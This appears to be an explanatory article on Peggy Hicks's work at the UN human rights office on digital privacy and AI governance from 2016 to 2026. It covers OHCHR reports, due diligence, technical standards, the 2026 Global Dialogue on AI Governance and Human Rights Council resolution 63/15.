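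The number of reports by the experts themselves fell only modestly in 2025. They presented 118 to the Council, down from 133 the year before, and 49 to the General Assembly, up from 48, according to ISHR's *Letter to UN Member States on Special Procedures reporting* (2026). The pandemic had cut the Council figure further, to 89 in both 2021 and 2022. But nearly half of the 2024 reports to the Council described country visits, so fewer visits are likely to mean fewer reports later. In 2026 states at the Council were also discussing whether the experts should report to the General Assembly less often. ISHR and other organisations objected that these reports kept human rights visible in New York, where states decide the UN's budget.

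## How technology and AI became part of her work, 2016 to 2026

OHCHR was already working on digital privacy when Hicks arrived in January 2016. The High Commissioner had reported on it in 2014, after the Snowden disclosures. A second report in September 2018 set out minimum standards for national data privacy laws, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, which follows digital policy. According to her official biographies, Hicks gives OHCHR strategic direction on subjects including "human rights in the digital age", but her part in the 2018 report is unknown.

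AI became part of Hicks's work in September 2019, when the states on the Human Rights Council asked OHCHR to hold an expert seminar and write a report on how AI, including profiling and automated decisions, might affect privacy. OHCHR held the seminar online in May 2020 and delivered the report a year late, in September 2021.

### The 2021 report and B-Tech

In OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, recommended that states ban any use of AI that cannot comply with human rights law, such as government "social scoring" of individuals. She recommended a moratorium on the sale and use of other high-risk systems until adequate safeguards were in place. She also asked states to stop using face recognition and similar tools to identify people at a distance in public places, at least until authorities could show that these tools were accurate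 and did not discriminate.

She was concerned about systems already in use. Police forces were predicting crime from records that reflected past bias against minorities, and some authorities were trying to read people's emotions from their faces, which has no solid scientific basis. An analysis of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks had found none fit for clinical use. Even a small error rate can harm many people when a system makes decisions on a large scale.

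Hicks presented the report to the press in Geneva on 15 September 2021 with Tim Engelhardt, an OHCHR human rights officer, as UN Geneva's *OHCHR Hybrid press conference* (2021) records. "This is not about not having AI," she said, according to the LA Times' *U.N. urges moratorium on use of AI that imperils human rights*. She complained that nobody had yet built a framework to ensure AI's proper use in areas critical to human rights. UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) quotes her as saying that the issue was "not about the risks in future, but the reality today". The recommendations were Bachelet's, and Hicks's role in drafting them is unknown.

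By then OHCHR was also running B-Tech, a project that works out how the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to technology companies. The Council had endorsed the Principles unanimously in 2011. Hicks later described B-Tech's work with some of the largest companies, including matching the risks of generative AI to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### Law, due diligence and remedy

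Hicks's public remarks on AI largely follow the Guiding Principles. States already have a duty under human rights law to protect people, including from companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, which they meet through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm an activity or product may do. People who suffer harm need a remedy.

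The 2021 report gives the example of a digital system for detecting welfare fraud in the Netherlands. The system let central and local authorities combine previously separate records on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. They aimed it at low-income and minority neighbourhoods. A court banned the system because it infringed the right to privacy.

The court could do this under existing human rights law, without a special law on AI. A state may interfere with privacy only on a legal basis, for a legitimate purpose, and no more than that purpose requires. Catching fraud is a legitimate purpose, but it is harder to decide whether the state needs to search the combined records of whole neighbourhoods, or could get the same result by checking claims that look suspicious for a specific reason. Targeting poor areas also raises the question of whether the state is meeting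 its duty not to discriminate.

Due diligence would mean asking these questions before anyone switched the system on. A company offering such software to a government would ask whom the software might wrongly flag and test whether it did so more often in some neighbourhoods. If the company could not fix the problem, it should not sell the software. The government would run its own checks, and both would monitor the results, since some errors appear only in use.

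People whom a system has already flagged need a remedy. Someone who loses a benefit needs to know that software played a part, get an explanation, and be able to appeal to an official who can reverse the decision. A ban like the Dutch one protects people in future but does not by itself repay anyone. At a July 2026 meeting that Hicks hosted, Elizabeth Tan of UNHCR explained that refugees face a similar problem at borders. If software makes an error when checking identities or translating interviews, people can lose access to asylum, and they may never learn how the authorities reached the decision.

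This approach is legally weakest on companies' obligations, because the Guiding Principles are not binding on their own and due diligence remains voluntary unless a state requires it. Türk has asked national human rights institutions to press for mandatory due diligence on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*.

### Technical standards and the Global Digital Compact

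OHCHR next extended this work to technical standards, the specifications that engineers and companies agree on so that products, such as Wi-Fi devices, work together or meet the same requirements. An AI standard might set out how to test a system for bias or what a developer must disclose about it. Standards are usually voluntary, but Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, has said that they end up regulating how people use technology and exercise their rights.

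The Council adopted a resolution in 2021 that covered standards and new technologies. In 2023, OHCHR published a report on the subject with recommendations for the bodies that write standards. Hicks's role in the report is unknown, but she later promoted its aims publicly.

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. In it, they called on standards bodies to develop AI standards that uphold human rights. They also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Tech Policy Press's *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* notes. OHCHR set up an advisory service under the Compact to help governments and others apply human rights to AI. No public record shows what Hicks did in the negotiations or in setting up the service.

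### Her case in 2025, and the objections

Hicks spoke about AI at several meetings in 2025. In June, at the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum, she said the debate had changed over the previous year or so, and that advocates now had to explain why human rights were relevant to innovation at all. She argued that respecting rights was "not a hurdle to innovation" but an asset. According to Digital Watch's *New Technologies and the Impact on Human Rights* (2025), she expected the companies and governments that learned to respect rights to make the greatest advances that benefit people.

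She asked for transparency about how organisations use technology, participation by everyone with a stake in it, and oversight with accountability. She argued for participation partly on practical grounds, saying that without civil society's involvement, policymakers would miss things they needed to know. When asked about the obstacles, she put inequality first. Developers build bias into their tools through the data they use, investors favour what will sell, and the people who could gain most from AI are likely to get it last. Data centres and computing power are also concentrated in a few countries.

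Hicks gave no example in that speech of a company that had gained by respecting rights. She was also talking about advances that benefit people, which may not be the most profitable ones. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, pressed this point on the same panel, saying that governments had balanced innovation against inclusion by creating "a human rights free zone for business", and that companies innovate mainly to capture markets, using patents and trade secrets to keep others out. If she is right, few companies will find respect for rights an asset until the law makes it expensive to ignore them.

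The views of Google's representative, Alexandra Walden, were closer to Hicks's. Walden said that AI was too important not to regulate, provided governments did it well, and that a company without an explicit commitment to the Guiding Principles could not say it was developing AI responsibly. She wanted rules proportionate to the risk, and she wanted each sector's regulator to cover AI in its own field instead of having a single AI regulator.

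Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in 2026 that the Trump administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" and that bureaucracy and central control would hold back AI's benefits, Common Dreams reported. Hicks has made no known reply to him. In July 2026 Türk, her superior, answered the general objection to regulation by comparing AI with medicines, cars and aircraft, which people trust because of safety standards. But he had said earlier in the speech that a new drug can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market. His comparison shows that regulation can make a technology trustworthy, but not that it can do so without delay.

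In July 2025, OHCHR organised a session on AI standards with the ITU and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. Hicks proposed that standards bodies adopt a four-step due diligence process, according to Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025). They would identify the risks to people's rights, use the findings in their work, track whether their measures worked, and tell the public how they were dealing with the effects. For example, a committee writing a standard for face recognition could ask whom the software tends to misidentify, require testing on those groups, check later whether errors had fallen, and publish the results. Hicks added that some technologies, including surveillance tools, should stay off the market until such protections existed.

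Karen McCabe of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards, supported the aim but described three difficulties. Engineers need measurable requirements, which are hard to derive from broad principles. Standards bodies work by consensus, but people in different parts of the world interpret rights differently. These bodies are not courts or regulators, so they cannot enforce rights.

Hicks had acknowledged part of the first problem herself. In *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (Maigné, 2025), a report on a conference about military AI, she says that it remains difficult to turn legal judgments that depend on context into software, and concludes that humans, not robots, must make life-and-death decisions. Her four steps avoid some of the difficulty because they govern how a committee works, without requiring it to express each right as a number. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute,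 Britain's national AI institute, noted that some of the most important AI standards are about management, and that people don't need to be computer scientists to write them. For engineers who need a measurement, the organisation Women at the Table was testing how well five language models understood five human rights, including privacy and health.

That does not settle disagreements about what a right requires or guarantee that anyone will use the result. Ostmann's institute had listed more than 250 AI standards. He said campaigners with few staff preferred a single general standard on human rights, but industry often uses narrower ones for particular sectors.

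A Czech participant suggested that all this came too late because the scientists who invent the technology were not part of the discussion. Hicks replied that many of those scientists work inside companies, and that the second phase of OHCHR's generative AI project would try to reach developers at the start of the design process.

### The Global Dialogue, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Kawamori (2026) reported for the UN in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* that governments, technology companies, academics and civil society took part. According to the Miami Herald, they discussed how to set rules for AI but did not intend to write a treaty.

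On the second day Hicks hosted the session on human rights, transparency and human oversight, which OHCHR and the World Bank had prepared together. She opened it, introduced the speakers and kept it on time. Her World Bank counterpart thanked another OHCHR official in particular for the preparation. Linda Bonyo, founder of the African organisation Lawyers Hub, and Óscar López, Spain's digital minister, chaired the session, and Türk gave the opening speech.

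The closing remarks are unattributed in the UN's machine-generated transcript, but the speaker was almost certainly Hicks. The speaker thanked the chairs and panellists, mentioned "our office" and its work on autonomous weapons, and asked everyone to clear the room for the next event.

She organised these remarks around the audience's answers to three questions, so the priorities she listed were partly theirs. To prevent harm, participants wanted due diligence, independent audits, and assessments of how AI affects children and women. For the next two years, they wanted clear legal obligations and "red lines", or things nobody should do with AI. They also chose independent testing, better access to remedy, and stronger human oversight as AI systems increasingly act on their own.

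Hicks proposed no red lines herself but suggested how they might come about. She wanted some of those present to go first, whether a country, a group of countries or a group of non-governmental organisations. They could state their own red lines and say how to enforce them. This approach would not have to wait for a treaty, but a declared limit binds only those who declare it, and the United States had already refused to take part in global rules. Shortly before, Jérôme Bellion-Jourdan of the Institute for Global Negotiation had urged negotiators to move away from fixed positions and seek agreements that serve several interests at once.

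On remedy, she said people keep asking OHCHR who is accountable when a system causes harm. She connected oversight of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to the office's work on autonomous weapons. Returning to Türk's theme of power, she said it was concentrated in a particular group of countries and companies, and she called for wider participation, especially from poorer countries. If the people affected had a real voice, she argued, they would push governments to put checks on companies and on government use of AI.

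Two months earlier, the Institute for Human Rights and Business had asked for something firmer. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for binding safeguards, including independent audits and disclosure of risks before release. The institute also wanted the Dialogue to settle what governments could do when a major AI company refused to cooperate, a case Hicks's closing remarks did not address.

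### States' duties, existential risk and resolution 63/15

Less than three weeks before the Dialogue, on 18 June, OHCHR published a report on states' duties across the whole life of an AI system, from design to use. The office thought these duties had received too little attention, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. It asked states to assess effects on human rights continuously and to look for harm to whole groups, including harm that builds up over many decisions or comes from several AI agents. Looking for harm to groups matters for remedy because someone appealing against a welfare decision usually sees only one case, and may have no way to show that the system flags an entire neighbourhood too often.

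OHCHR also recommended that states not use AI in high-risk areas such as policing, border control, welfare and the military where they cannot reduce the risks effectively. It said public bodies should get an independent assessment when they buy an AI system, and governments should stop companies from using excessive claims of trade secrecy to block people's access to justice. Hicks's role in the report is unknown, though she raised audits, remedy and oversight again on 7 July.

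Türk went further in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, shortly before his second term began. He warned that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity and called for "cast-iron guarantees" to secure it (Reuters, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). He wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026), and said that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over the technology (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

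Hicks has made no known public statement on existential risk. Her closest remarks concern autonomous weapons and the need for humans to make life-and-death decisions. In 2021 she stressed present harms over future ones, but she was presenting a report on privacy, not assessing extreme risks. Türk's warning is the position of the head of her office and not necessarily her own.

On 6 October the Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. The law professor Yuval Shany wrote in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* that the Council had passed resolutions on new digital technologies every two years since 2019, but this was its first detailed one on AI alone. Thirteen states from four regions sponsored it. They reaffirmed that international law applies to AI from design to use, and in the preamble they supported due diligence, meaningful human oversight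 and effective remedies, all of which Hicks had argued for. Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in several ways. Council resolutions are not legally binding, and this one allows for differences in national circumstances and capacity, so each government can still decide much of what it will do.
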